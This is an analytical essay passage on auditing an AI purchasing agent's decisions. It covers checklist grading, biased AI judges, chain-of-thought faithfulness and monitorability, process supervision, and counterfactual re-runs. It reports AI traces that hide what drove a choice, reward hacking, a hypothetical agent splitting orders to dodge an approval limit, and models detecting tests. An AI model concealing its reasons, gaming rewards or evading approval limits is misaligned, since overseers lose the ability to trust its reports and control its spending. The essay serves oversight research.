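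The reviewer could compare the agent with a careful human buyer, a natural choice because the manufacturer would otherwise have employed one. But a human buyer might take a day to do the searches that an agent does in minutes, so an agent could search as thoroughly as the buyer and still have ignored information it could easily have found. In other respects the comparison is too demanding. A buyer with twenty years in the trade might have heard about the foundry's troubles from a friend, or noticed on a visit that half the furnaces were cold.

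The reviewer can also compare the agent with similar AI systems by giving twenty of them the same task and information and counting how many find the article. The test costs little to run, and its standard adjusts automatically as the technology improves. However, if all twenty share a blind spot, such as never checking trade magazines, the reviewer will excuse a mistake that any experienced buyer would have avoided.

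The reviewer could also ask what another few seconds of searching would have found. Taken literally, this question sets no limit on how long the agent should search, though it seems fair because each search costs so little. Suppose one more check costs five cents and has one chance in a thousand of revealing something that would save $400,000. The check is worth $400 on average, or 8,000 times its cost. By this reasoning, the agent should continue until the chance of finding anything useful is almost zero. As it continues, it collects irrelevant and misleading material, and the purchasing manager has to answer more questions.

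Hindsight makes this standard even harsher, because a reviewer who knows the foundry failed will search for its name with "insolvency" and find the article immediately.

A better version would combine the last two standards. The reviewer gives twenty fresh copies of the agent, or of similar systems, the information the original agent had gathered by 3 March. The reviewer gives each one more minute to search pages from before that date and doesn't tell them that anything went wrong. If 18 find the article, the original agent missed something easy. If only one does, the omission is excusable. The reviewer must also ask whether the article would have changed the decision or its terms. Here it probably would have, because the deposit was negotiable.

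The human standard is still useful for the parts of the decision that don't depend on searching, such as recognizing that a large deposit is dangerous when the supplier is in debt. The standard should also be stricter for larger purchases, since a buyer doesn't need a credit report on the supplier to order $200 of screws.

Delaware's gross negligence threshold is probably too lenient for everyday use, because an agent doesn't need protection from ruinous damages. The manufacturer could change the agent's instructions after an ordinary lapse, and consider taking purchasing away from it only after gross negligence.

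### Grading reasoning with a checklist

Grading an agent's reasoning is harder than counting what it did, particularly when careful people could reach different conclusions. In the largest attempt, *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 moral scenarios and had experts write a checklist for each. They chose moral problems because many have more than one defensible answer, so a grader can't just check the conclusion. Business decisions often have more than one defensible answer too, which is one reason courts leave them to directors.

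In 58.6% of the scenarios, the model advises a person. For example, a user wonders whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend cooked to show they care. In the rest, the model acts by itself, as when a research agent could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules.

The researchers recruited 53 people with training in moral philosophy, about two thirds of whom had a doctorate. For every scenario, one of them wrote at least 20 criteria for good reasoning, and a second expert reviewed and edited them. Each criterion was supposed to be objective and to cover a single point. The total came to 23,018, in five groups:

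- identifying the relevant considerations (39%);
- explaining how the considerations bear on one another (24%);
- giving helpful guidance on the available actions (16%);
- reasoning clearly and systematically (13%);
- avoiding illegal or harmful advice (8%).

The experts also gave each criterion a weight, from +3 for something critically important to −3 for something critically detrimental. Fewer than one in ten criteria had negative weights. A response scores 100 if it meets every positive criterion and no negative one, and 0 if it meets every negative criterion and no positive one.

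A checklist for the foundry contract could follow the same pattern:

- +3: checks whether the supplier is likely to survive the contract
- +3: works out what the firm would lose if the supplier failed
- +2: compares other suppliers
- +2: asks the purchasing manager about unusual terms
- +1: says how confident it is
- −3: makes a claim about the supplier without evidence

The absolute values of the weights add up to 14. The careful agent gets full marks. The careless one gets nothing, because it called the foundry reliable without checking. If it had left that sentence out, it would have scored 3 out of 14, or 21%, for the omission alone. An agent that did everything except check the foundry's finances would score 79%, even though it had missed the most important fact about the deal. Since an agent can score well despite a serious omission, the manufacturer should make some criteria compulsory.

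A checklist like this should reward good reasoning whichever conclusion it supports. Chiu and colleagues tested theirs on 30 of the dilemmas. One group of experts wrote low-, medium- and high-quality reasoning for an assigned conclusion, and the scores differed significantly between the three levels. Another group wrote high-quality reasoning for the opposite conclusion. The two high-quality sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.56). This suggests that a checklist can distinguish good reasoning from bad without favouring one answer, which is encouraging for process-based review.

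The same result shows the risk of setting a pass mark too high. Experts doing their best scored only a little over half, though they each had about 500 words to cover more than 20 criteria. A reviewer who required 80% would have failed most of them. Before choosing a pass mark for the purchasing agent, the manufacturer should find out how its own best buyers score on the same checklist.

### What the scores showed

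The researchers graded 14 models from 2025 on half of the scenarios. They mainly scored reasoning traces rather than final answers, although for some commercial models only generated summaries of the traces were available. On average, the traces satisfied 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harm but only 47.9% of those about connecting the considerations to one another. The averages for the other three groups of criteria were between 50% and 54%. Claude Opus 4.1 often discussed the considerations in a detached way and recommended a compromise without concrete steps. Similarly, a purchasing agent might list the foundry's debts and then sign the contract without explaining why the debts were acceptable.

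Scores on other well-known tests did not predict these results. The correlations with a test of mathematics, a test of programming, a broad test of expert knowledge and a ranking based on users' preferences were all between −0.25 and 0.22. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was known for its results in mathematics and programming competitions, satisfied only 26.9% of the criteria about connecting considerations, the lowest figure of any model. With 14 models, however, a correlation near zero is compatible with a true one of up to about 0.5 in either direction, so the data rule out a strong relationship but not a moderate one. Even so, a manufacturer shouldn't assume that a model that is good at calculation will weigh a supplier's debts sensibly.

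Length also affected the scores. In several model families, smaller models scored higher than larger ones, perhaps because they wrote out more steps and so met more criteria. When the researchers adjusted for length, the largest model came first in four of the five families. A purchasing agent could similarly earn marks by mentioning every possible risk without acting on any of them.

In *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) had already criticized tests that grade only a model's moral verdict. Such tests can't distinguish valid reasoning from pattern matching, and a model that is right for the wrong reasons is unreliable in unfamiliar situations. They want a model to reason in two linked steps. It first turns an abstract value, such as loyalty, into a specific rule for the situation, then checks whether each action's likely consequences comply with that rule.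 For the purchasing agent, the value might be prudence and the rule to pay no large deposit to a company in debt. They tested only open models, whose results varied widely. The models were particularly weak at abductive reasoning, which is finding the explanation or interpretation that best fits the facts.

### Are the models bad at it, or are the checklists?

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argued that models reason better than their original scores on the *MoReBench* dilemmas suggest. The experts had written checklists while the models had written open-ended answers, so Zhu and Lazar had the models write checklists too. On 100 dilemmas, checklists by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro captured between 83.6% and 89.0% of what the human checklists contained. The same models' open-ended answers had scored between 68.2% and 71.9%. Four much smaller models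 captured more than 81%, although their open-ended answers had scored below 59%.

The models' checklists also contained points that the experts had left out. In 100 dilemmas chosen to favour the humans, the comparison with 11 models found 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's checklist and 2,542 that appeared only in the human one. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some of the additional points may not be moral considerations. Many are general advice about reasoning well, such as distinguishing facts from assumptions.

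Their most serious criticism concerns the wording of the human criteria. The experts' instructions required each criterion to describe something that most good answers would include. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 criteria for the public dilemmas against this requirement, and another model reviewed its changes. The two models rewrote 44% of the criteria, many of which had required too much at once. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

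This criticism is partly convincing. If a criterion requires an agent to check the foundry's debts, explain their cause and describe them frankly, an agent that only checks them gets no credit. But the rewritten checklists may be too easy. A small model, Gemma 3 4B, passed 4,013 of the 4,581 rewritten criteria with positive weights, slightly more than the much larger Claude Sonnet 4. A test that nearly every model passes does little to separate careful reasoning from careless reasoning. AI systems both rewrote the criteria and graded the answers, so it would also help to know whether the original experts accept the new versions.

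The checklist-writing results are less reassuring for the manufacturer than for the models' defenders. The careless agent could probably have written an excellent checklist for buying from a foundry, with the supplier's finances near the top, but it didn't check those finances. For process-based review, the gap between what a model can list and what it includes in its answer matters at least as much as the length of the list.

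Zhu and Lazar also note that nobody has compared models with humans on the moral-analysis task, so a score of 60% could be worse or better than a person's. The closest evidence comes from the 30 expert-written cases in *MoReBench*, which suggest that people wouldn't do especially well either. Zhu and Lazar add that checklists can't test whether a recommendation follows logically from the reasoning, and that their results don't settle whether models make their judgments for the right sort of reasons. Julia Haas and colleagues are more sceptical in their roadmap for evaluating moral competence, published in *Nature* in 2026. According to Zhu and Lazar, Haas and colleagues argue that acceptable outputs are not enough to establish competence, and that evidence of genuine moral understanding is lacking.

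### AI systems as graders

*MoReBench* uses an AI judge because grading 23,000 criteria by hand for every new model is impractical. To choose the judge, the researchers had two experts grade 7,176 combinations of response and criterion, then compared several models' grades with the experts'. The best model scored 77.5 out of 100 in its worst category of responses, on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms. The researchers used one that scored 76.3 because it cost about an eightieth as much. A judge with that accuracy may be good enough to rank models over thousands of criteria, but it is much less reliable for deciding whether one agent was careless with one contract.

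The errors are often systematic, which makes them more serious than random ones. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) catalogues biases in AI judges, including "fallacy oversight", in which a judge misses faulty logic. This bias would be particularly damaging to process-based review, because a judge that gives full marks to any reasoning with the right answer is in effect reviewing the outcome.

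Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, repeated the test on newer systems, using seven language models and eight "typed decision models", which give a probability for each option without writing any text. The systems compared pairs of correct answers to 500 questions, mostly in mathematics and science. Another model then ruined the reasoning of the better answer in each pair but kept its conclusion. In the median typed model, the probability of preferring that answer fell by 0.83, so these judges do react to bad reasoning. But the bad reasoning was absurd. One answer used unicorn horns and a dragon's scale to calculate the price of a pen. The test doesn't show whether a judge would notice a more likely mistake, such as a purchasing agent using last year's accounts.

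The same judges were much worse at ignoring style. When the better answer was rewritten in an emotional tone, a typical typed model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, so tone might not explain the whole drop. Still, a reviewer of purchasing decisions should probably see the agent's reasoning in a standard format.

A more capable judge only partly solves the problem. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that stronger judges had smaller biases, but one of the stronger models still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when two answers swapped places. Asking several judges to vote didn't help much, because they tended to make the same mistakes. With one small model, accuracy was 46.3% for a single vote and 48.2% for five. Even for the less correlated models, the correlation between errors was around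 0.7. By the formula used earlier for repeated purchases, five such votes are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones.

### Judges that already have an answer

An AI judge can also investigate a decision properly and then ignore what it found. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa et al., 2026) studied judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files to check whether another agent had completed its task. Each judge assessed every task three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated the process with a false note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion. Across four judges and five sets of tasks, the note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct.

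In one case, an agent had to move 200 rows of data into a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, but failed the agent anyway because of the supposed expert's note. This pattern, in which the judge investigated, stated the right conclusion, and then deferred to the supposed expert, accounted for 67% to 75% of the harmful reversals by the two Claude models in the study. The Claude judges were also more likely to change a correct verdict when they had investigated for longer, while the other two judges showed the opposite tendency.

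A note that asserted a fault influenced the judge much more than one that asked it to check for the fault. In four of the five sets of tasks, it was also easier to persuade a judge that good work was bad than that bad work was good. If the purchasing manager writes "the agent clearly didn't check this supplier" at the top of the file, an AI reviewer may agree with her even after finding 14 searches in the log. She should instead ask the reviewer to list the checks that the agent made.

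Past decisions can have a similar effect. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed models three similar cases, then had them decide refund and insurance claims under written rules. One customer wanted a refund for a computer game after an update removed a feature he had paid for. He had played for three hours, over the two-hour limit for an automatic refund, but the rules allowed exceptions. When the three earlier cases were marked "deny", DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused the refund in all six attempts. When the researchers changed only those markings to "approve", it granted the refund all six times.

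Across 65 borderline requests, the same change raised the approval rate by 41.7 percentage points for DeepSeek and 32.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna. The facts of the earlier cases had the opposite effect. When those cases came without decisions, DeepSeek approved a request 26.2 points less often if their facts supported approval than if they supported denial, perhaps because the new request looked weak by comparison. The effect was about the same for requests that human annotators would have approved and those they would have denied, so it wasn't just a correction towards the right answer.

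The researchers chose requests that were close calls for DeepSeek, and the earlier decisions had much less effect when their cases were less similar to the request. Even so, the problem could easily arise in purchasing. If a reviewer's file includes three earlier foundry contracts marked "properly approved", the reviewer may approve the fourth because of the labels. The purchasing agent may do the same when it looks up the firm's past orders.

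An AI judge's explanation may not reveal what influenced its verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) asked five small open models to compare two summaries of a document. In most of the experiments, the summaries were paraphrases with the same content, so the models had little basis for preferring either. Each summary came with a false label saying what kind of system had written it. When the true labels were revealed, the models changed between 76% and 85% of their verdicts. They also rewrote much of their explanations when labels changed, even if the verdict stayed the same. Giving them criteria such as accuracy and completeness hardly reduced the revisions.

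With a stricter procedure, called an "evidence lock", judges changed their verdicts much less often after the true labels appeared. The judge first had to write notes on each criterion, with quotations from the texts, and could not edit them afterwards. It then scored the summaries using only those notes. Judges who followed this procedure changed only 5% to 22% of their verdicts. The models were small, the task was narrow and the study reports no confidence intervals, so the exact figures may not apply to a current model reviewing a contract. But the procedure takes little extra work, and a human auditor could follow it too.

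### Hiding the result

These experiments tested how labels, notes and earlier rulings affect AI judges, but not how knowing a decision's outcome affects them. The results make it likely, but don't prove, that AI reviewers have something like the outcome bias that psychologists have found in people.

The manufacturer can test its AI reviewer for outcome bias. It takes 200 old purchasing files, adds "the supplier delivered on time" to one copy of each and "the supplier became insolvent" to another, and has the reviewer grade every copy in a separate session. Any consistent difference between the grades is outcome bias. The manufacturer can also plant small mistakes in the files, such as accounts from the wrong year, to find out whether the reviewer is reading the reasoning.

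If the reviewer fails the first test, the manufacturer can combine the blind review described earlier with an evidence lock. The reviewer would get the agent's logs up to the signing on 3 March, write locked notes on what the agent checked and missed, and then give a grade. It would learn of the insolvency only after grading. The reviewer could still change its grade, but would have to name the fact in the March file that justified the change.

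Deleting the result from the file may not hide it from the reviewer. A reviewer with internet access can find the insolvency in one search, and a model trained after August may already know about it. The manufacturer can replace the foundry's name with a made-up one, but then the reviewer can't check the original accounts. Alternatively, it can restrict the reviewer to copies of web pages saved before 3 March. Few firms keep such an archive, though, and a public one may not include the trade magazine.

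Whoever prepares the file may also know the result. An employee who has spent August looking for another foundry will remember the magazine article and may include it with the accounts, as though the agent had seen it. The reviewer would then blame the agent for ignoring an article it never found. It is safer to have software assemble the file from the logs and have the fresh copies of the agent search for missed information.

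Blinding also doesn't correct a reviewer's other weaknesses. A confident tone or the purchasing manager's opinion can still sway a reviewer who doesn't know that the foundry failed.

Sometimes the result is also the only way to discover a mistake. Suppose the foundry had forged its accounts, and the agent relied on them. The same accounts would deceive a blind reviewer. After the insolvency, an investigator might notice that the auditor named in the accounts didn't exist, which the agent could have checked in seconds. The manufacturer should therefore review serious failures a second time with the result known and, in this case, add a check on auditors to the agent's instructions. Whether the original agent was careless is a separate question. The fairest test is to give fresh copies of the agent the same decision and count how many think to check the auditor without a hint.

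## Whether an AI's recorded reasoning shows how it decided

A reviewer who judges decisions by their process needs an accurate record of that process. A board's main record is its minutes. The company secretary or a lawyer usually writes them after the meeting, and may choose the wording with a future lawsuit in mind. But a court doesn't have to rely on minutes, because the people who attended can testify. Much of what the judges knew about Trans Union's two-hour meeting came from the directors. Lawyers can question each director separately, then compare their answers and check them against documents from the time.

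An agent writes its reasoning trace while it is deciding, so hindsight can't affect it. Nothing the purchasing agent wrote on 3 March could be an excuse for the foundry's insolvency in August. But the agent normally has no separate memory of the decision. If the manufacturer asks it in September why it chose the foundry, it reads the old log and produces a new explanation, much as a stranger with the same file might. The reviewer therefore depends heavily on how complete the trace is.

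A trace can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out what determined the choice. Suppose the agent, while searching the purchasing manager's email for last year's delivery dates, opened a message in which she praised the foundry's sales director. In its trace, the agent compares prices and deposits but never mentions the message. The manufacturer can't tell from the trace alone whether the message affected the choice.

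### How researchers test a trace

Researchers call a trace faithful to the degree that it reports what actually determined the answer. The usual test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
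4. Check whether the trace in those cases acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers whose traces acknowledge the hint. The test doesn't require access to the model's internals, because the researchers added the hint themselves and changed nothing else.

A model's choice may change from run to run by chance, so a single pair of runs can mislead. The manufacturer could run its agent 50 times with the manager's email in the file and 50 times without it. Suppose the agent picks the foundry 46 times with the email and 21 times without. The email then accounts for roughly 25 of the 46 choices. If the manager's opinion appears as a reason in only nine of the 46 traces, the agent disclosed the email's influence in at most about 36% of the cases where it changed the choice.

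Researchers can also test whether a model relies on its trace by editing it. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning of Claude models short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer with corrupted reasoning, the answer probably didn't depend on that reasoning. The results varied a great deal from task to task, so a model's answers may depend on its trace in arithmetic but not in other tasks.

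### What the tests have found

In an early study from 2023, Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted toward the bias, but their explanations didn't mention it.

Anthropic's researchers repeated the test in 2025 on models trained to reason at length. According to Young, their study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, found that when a hint changed the model's answer, the reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Unfaithful traces tended to be longer than faithful ones, so a reviewer shouldn't take length as a sign of openness. When further training taught models to exploit a hint for reward, their reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

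Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download. He used 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint, which produced 10,276 switched answers. The average faithfulness rate was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The number of parameters a model used explained little of the variation. The kind of hint made a large difference:

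| What the hint told the model | Switched answers whose traces acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had given this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata listed this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had got this answer by unauthorized access | 79.4% |

Models least often disclosed the hints that resemble information found in ordinary office work. An AI purchasing agent will rarely come across a stolen answer key, but it will constantly see what the firm did last time and what senior people think.

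These percentages depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's version and 39% in Anthropic's, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit, the judge was more generous or the model had changed. Even on the same cases, two methods of classifying traces gave averages of 82.6% and 69.7%. A manufacturer therefore can't look up a model's faithfulness rate and apply it to purchasing.

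Young also searched for words that referred to the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. He suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgment in their outputs. Part of the gap may have a simpler explanation. A final answer to a multiple-choice question can be very short, and a keyword search also counts traces that mention the professor only to disagree with him. Whatever the cause, a firm that stores only its agent's final reports will lose most of these disclosures.

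Young's hints came with the question, whereas an agent gets most of its information by using tools. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested whether this difference matters. They gave 15 open-weight models scenarios, such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees, along with evidence of the user's views. The evidence appeared either in the user's message or, in the same words, in a tool's output. It was either a plain summary of the user's preference or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer that preference.

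A trace counted only if it recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the preference, so a mention of the preference was not enough. All 15 models met this standard less often when the preference came from a tool, and also less often when they had to infer it. The preference in the purchasing manager's email came from a tool and had to be inferred.

Gema and colleagues then calculated how often an answer followed the preference without the trace recording the decision:

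undisclosed influence = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose traces record the decision)

If half of the answers follow the preference and 60% of those have traces that record the decision, the rate of undisclosed influence is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. On every model, the rate was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool results than for user messages.

Some of this may be coincidence. Each question had two sides, and answers matched the user's preference only 43% to 58% of the time, so a model with its own leanings could have matched it by chance. The researchers reduced this problem by excluding cases where the model took a firm position when shown no preference. The comparison between tools and messages is more trustworthy than the totals because the wording of the preference was identical in both.

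Neither instructing nor warning the models reliably helped. Telling them to attribute every relevant fact to its source narrowed the gap in undisclosed influence between user messages and tools for seven models and widened it for four. For four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because undisclosed influence from user messages rose. Warning the models that a monitor would read their reasoning never changed the gap by more than 7 points.

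An influence can also act before the model writes anything. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) describes an experiment with four models that could answer with or without written reasoning. In both modes, the models trusted sources with impossible statistics and sources with valid ones almost equally. If the purchasing agent treats a polished credit report as reliable from the outset, it may never question the report in its trace.

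Researchers have found unfaithful reasoning without planting any hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), models sometimes reached an answer through a plainly illogical step and presented that step as sound. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rating its own work in a separate session, flagged all 13 cases that humans had confirmed, but it also flagged 40 of the other 56 questions, so the result is weak evidence that the model could recognize its own errors.

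### When a task is too hard to do without writing

These results concern influences that a model can follow without much work. Choosing option C because a professor likes it, for example, takes no calculation. Korbak, Balesni and many colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that traces are much more informative when the task is difficult.

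Their argument rests on how a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, handles information. The model produces text one piece at a time. For each piece, information passes up through a fixed number of layers, and the later layers' results can reach the earlier ones only through the text the model has written. A long chain of steps that each depend on the last therefore has to pass through the model's written reasoning at some point, because the model needs that text as working memory.

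Korbak and colleagues distinguish between needing to reason in writing and merely tending to do so. An agent may write out a simple comparison of two prices because training has given it the habit, and a later model, or the same model under different instructions, might skip this step. If the agent has to combine four quotations, a credit report and a payment schedule to find the break-even chance of failure, it may be unable to get the right answer without writing down intermediate results.

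A reviewer can therefore rely on the trace more for some questions than for others. It is fairly good evidence of how the agent calculated the risk on a complicated contract, but poor evidence that the agent had no preference for a familiar supplier, since a preference can decide a close choice without any written steps. An elaborate scheme, such as splitting orders among several suppliers for months to stay below a spending limit, would probably require some written planning.

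Korbak and colleagues acknowledge limits to this defence of traces. The text a model needs as working memory may be readable and harmless while something else determines its choice. The model will probably use words in their normal sense because it was trained on human writing, but this is not guaranteed. As models become able to do more without writing, fewer tasks will be difficult enough to require them to write out their reasoning.

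Monitorability is a weaker property than faithfulness. A trace is monitorable if a reader can use it to detect bad behaviour, even if it doesn't include everything that shaped the answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring legibility (whether a reader can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the reasoning contains the steps needed to reach the answer). A general-purpose language model can score both with little compute. Neither score would reveal the influence of the manager's email, because a clear comparison of prices can be a complete argument for the foundry even if the email determined the choice.

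Gema and colleagues measured how much a monitor gains from reading traces. They had the monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, score how far answers had been tailored to the user's preference, and calculated how often it would rank a tailored answer above an untailored one. With the trace, it did so 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. When the preference came from the user's message, the trace improved the result by one or two percentage points over reading the conversation and answer alone. When the preference came from a tool, there was no clear improvement.

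OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor and that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers more than once. Several safety experts told the magazine they worried less about Astra than about the precedent. If other companies take the technique further, models might eventually do most of their reasoning without writing it down.

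### Rewarding answers and rewarding steps

How far a trace can be trusted also depends on what the developer rewarded in training. In outcome supervision, a checker compares only the final answer with the correct one, and training makes solutions that ended correctly more likely, without scoring the steps in between. In process supervision, a person, or a second model trained on such marks, marks each step as right or wrong, and training favours the steps marked right. A solution with two errors that cancel out gets full marks under outcome supervision but fails under process supervision.

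*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on school arithmetic problems. Annotators read the model's solutions and marked the first step with a major mistake. The researchers measured how often the final answer was wrong, and how often a solution with the right answer contained a wrong step. The table gives three of their results. In each, a reward model (a model trained to score solutions) helped choose the best of 96 attempts.

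| How the model learned | Wrong final answer | Wrong step despite a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for final answers only | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation, then rewards for each step | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The models' final answers were about equally good, but the model that had learned only from final answers was more likely to reach them through wrong steps. The figures for wrong steps are rough, because annotators often disagreed. The 12.4% would fall to 2.1% if a mistake counted only when both annotators saw it, and rise to 22.8% if one annotator was enough.

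Uesato and colleagues also found that step labels weren't always necessary. They trained a reward model only on whether final answers were correct, yet its scores agreed more closely with human marks for individual steps than with the answer labels it was trained on. A model that first learned to imitate example solutions and was then rewarded with those scores made wrong steps in just 3.4% of the solutions where its final answer was correct. In arithmetic, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so a correct answer is good evidence that the steps were correct. The connection is weaker in purchasing, where an agent can skip every check on a supplier and still receive the goods on time.

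OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) describes work by Lightman and colleagues on harder, competition-style mathematics. A model wrote many solutions to each problem, and a reward model picked one. A reward model trained on labels for each step picked a correct solution for about 78% of the problems, compared with about 72% for one trained on final answers. OpenAI added that process supervision trains a model to produce reasoning that people endorse.

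Reasoning that people endorse may still be unfaithful. Both studies tested whether the steps were correct, but not whether they had produced the answer. A purchasing agent could choose the foundry because of the manager's email and then write an error-free price comparison, which would get full marks from a grader who checks the steps.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first model, R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the right tags, regardless of what the reasoning contained. During training, the model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its recorded reasoning became longer and included more checking of earlier steps, but it was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

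For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping the reasoning trace in one language, which slightly reduced performance. It scored helpfulness on the final summary only, but safety on both the trace and the summary. Training therefore put some direct pressure on R1's reasoning to look acceptable.

DeepSeek tried rewarding individual reasoning steps but gave up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists its reasons. Steps in general reasoning were hard to define and hard to check for correctness, and using a model to score them led to reward hacking, in which the model being trained exploits flaws in the scoring. The final answer to a mathematics problem is much easier to check than the individual steps.

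*PRO-Step* (2026) reports that research on rewarding reasoning steps has continued mostly in formal subjects, where logic settles whether a step is right. Its own method is for systems that search for documents, and it scores each step on both its logic and its support in the documents found. Searching for documents is closer to what a purchasing agent does. A grader could check the agent's claim that a foundry has heavy debts against the foundry's accounts.

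The value of an agent's action is harder to score. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that researchers have to estimate it from eventual outcomes. Luck can therefore still affect the scores for individual steps. If few suppliers in the training data failed, a grader may learn to give low scores for checking suppliers' accounts.

Scoring a model's reasoning traces can teach it to write acceptable reasons without acting any better, much as a firm can improve its paperwork but not its decisions. *VeriGate* (2026) gives a related warning about models that score individual steps, which it says should not be the main source of reward. Korbak and colleagues are more open to supervising reasoning. They think some supervision could make models substantially safer, perhaps with an acceptable loss of monitorability, but say the trade-off needs more research.

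### Keeping traces away from graders

OpenAI considers direct grading of reasoning traces during reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage of training, one of the clearest risks to monitorability. It says it keeps traces away from the automated graders that help set the reward, though a grader can still read the agent's final answer and check what it did. Making the reasoning look good then earns no direct reward, so developers have more reason to believe the traces.

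Keeping graders from seeing a model's reasoning traces takes care. In some of the training for recent OpenAI models, graders saw traces by accident. OpenAI published an analysis of the consequences and argued that the mistake had not damaged monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, written from outside the company, mostly agrees with that analysis.

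Training can influence a trace even when graders never see it. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same parts of a model help write both the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to look good may also make the reasoning look good. Developers also read traces to find flaws in their training tasks, and repeatedly fixing those flaws may gradually favour models whose traces reveal less.

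The manufacturer could create the same problem with its reviews. Suppose an auditor objects to 12 of the agent's purchases because the reasons in the traces are poor. If the developer retrains the agent until its traces stop drawing objections, the next auditor will see better traces, but nobody will know whether the agent buys more carefully. The developer could more safely use the traces to find the fault, then reward changes in what the agent does, such as getting a credit report before it pays a large deposit.

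### Checks that do not depend on the trace

The agent's automatic logs don't depend on what it writes, and a reviewer learns more from them by reading whole sequences. Three $9,000 orders from the same supplier may look harmless until she notices that the agent needs approval for anything above $10,000. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar lesson from limited internal use of a model that could work on one task for a long time. OpenAI saw failures that its earlier tests had missed, so it paused access and added monitoring of the model's whole course of action before restoring access.

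A log shows what the agent did but not why. To find out why, the reviewer can re-run the decision with one fact changed, as with the full warehouse in the copper example. She should try irrelevant facts as well as important ones, since only the important ones should affect the choice. She can double the foundry's debts and see whether the agent still pays the deposit, then, in a separate run, replace the sales director's name and check whether the decision changes. A bank can do the same with the first name on a loan application, which may reveal discrimination that does not appear in any trace.

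Changing one fact at a time can miss a cause when another fact would have been enough by itself. Suppose the foundry offers the lowest price and has the manager's praise, and the agent chooses it in 46 of 50 runs. The agent still chooses it 45 times when the reviewer removes only the praise, and 44 times when the reviewer makes only the price ordinary, so neither fact seems to matter. When the reviewer changes both, the number drops to 12, which shows that both facts influenced the choice and either was enough without the other.

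The altered file also has to be consistent. If the reviewer doubles the debts in the accounts but leaves the credit score unchanged, the agent may react to the contradiction. It may also recognize that it is in a test and behave differently. In experiments by Gema and colleagues, up to 14.1% of one model's traces showed signs of this under one set of conditions, and the researchers excluded those cases from their main results.

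To re-run a decision months later, the manufacturer needs the same version of the model, the same instructions and copies of everything the agent read. Re-running the decision on a newer model would only show how that model decides. Developers retire old models, so the manufacturer should ask for access to the old version in its contract.

Researchers can also examine a model's internal states, the numbers it computes while it produces text. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, studied models working through moral questions in four steps. Another AI scored how much each step relied on each of five ethical theories, such as those that judge an act by its consequences or by duty. The researchers then trained linear probes, which are simple statistical models, to predict those scores from the internal states alone.

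The probes' errors were 17% to 22% smaller than those of a baseline that knew only which step the model was on. The most informative layer was layer 63 of 81 in one model and layer 17 of 81 in another, so an auditor can't assume that the best layer to probe in one model will be the best in another. Because the probes learned from another AI's reading of the text, they show that internal states carry information about what the model wrote, but not that a probe can find an influence the text left out.

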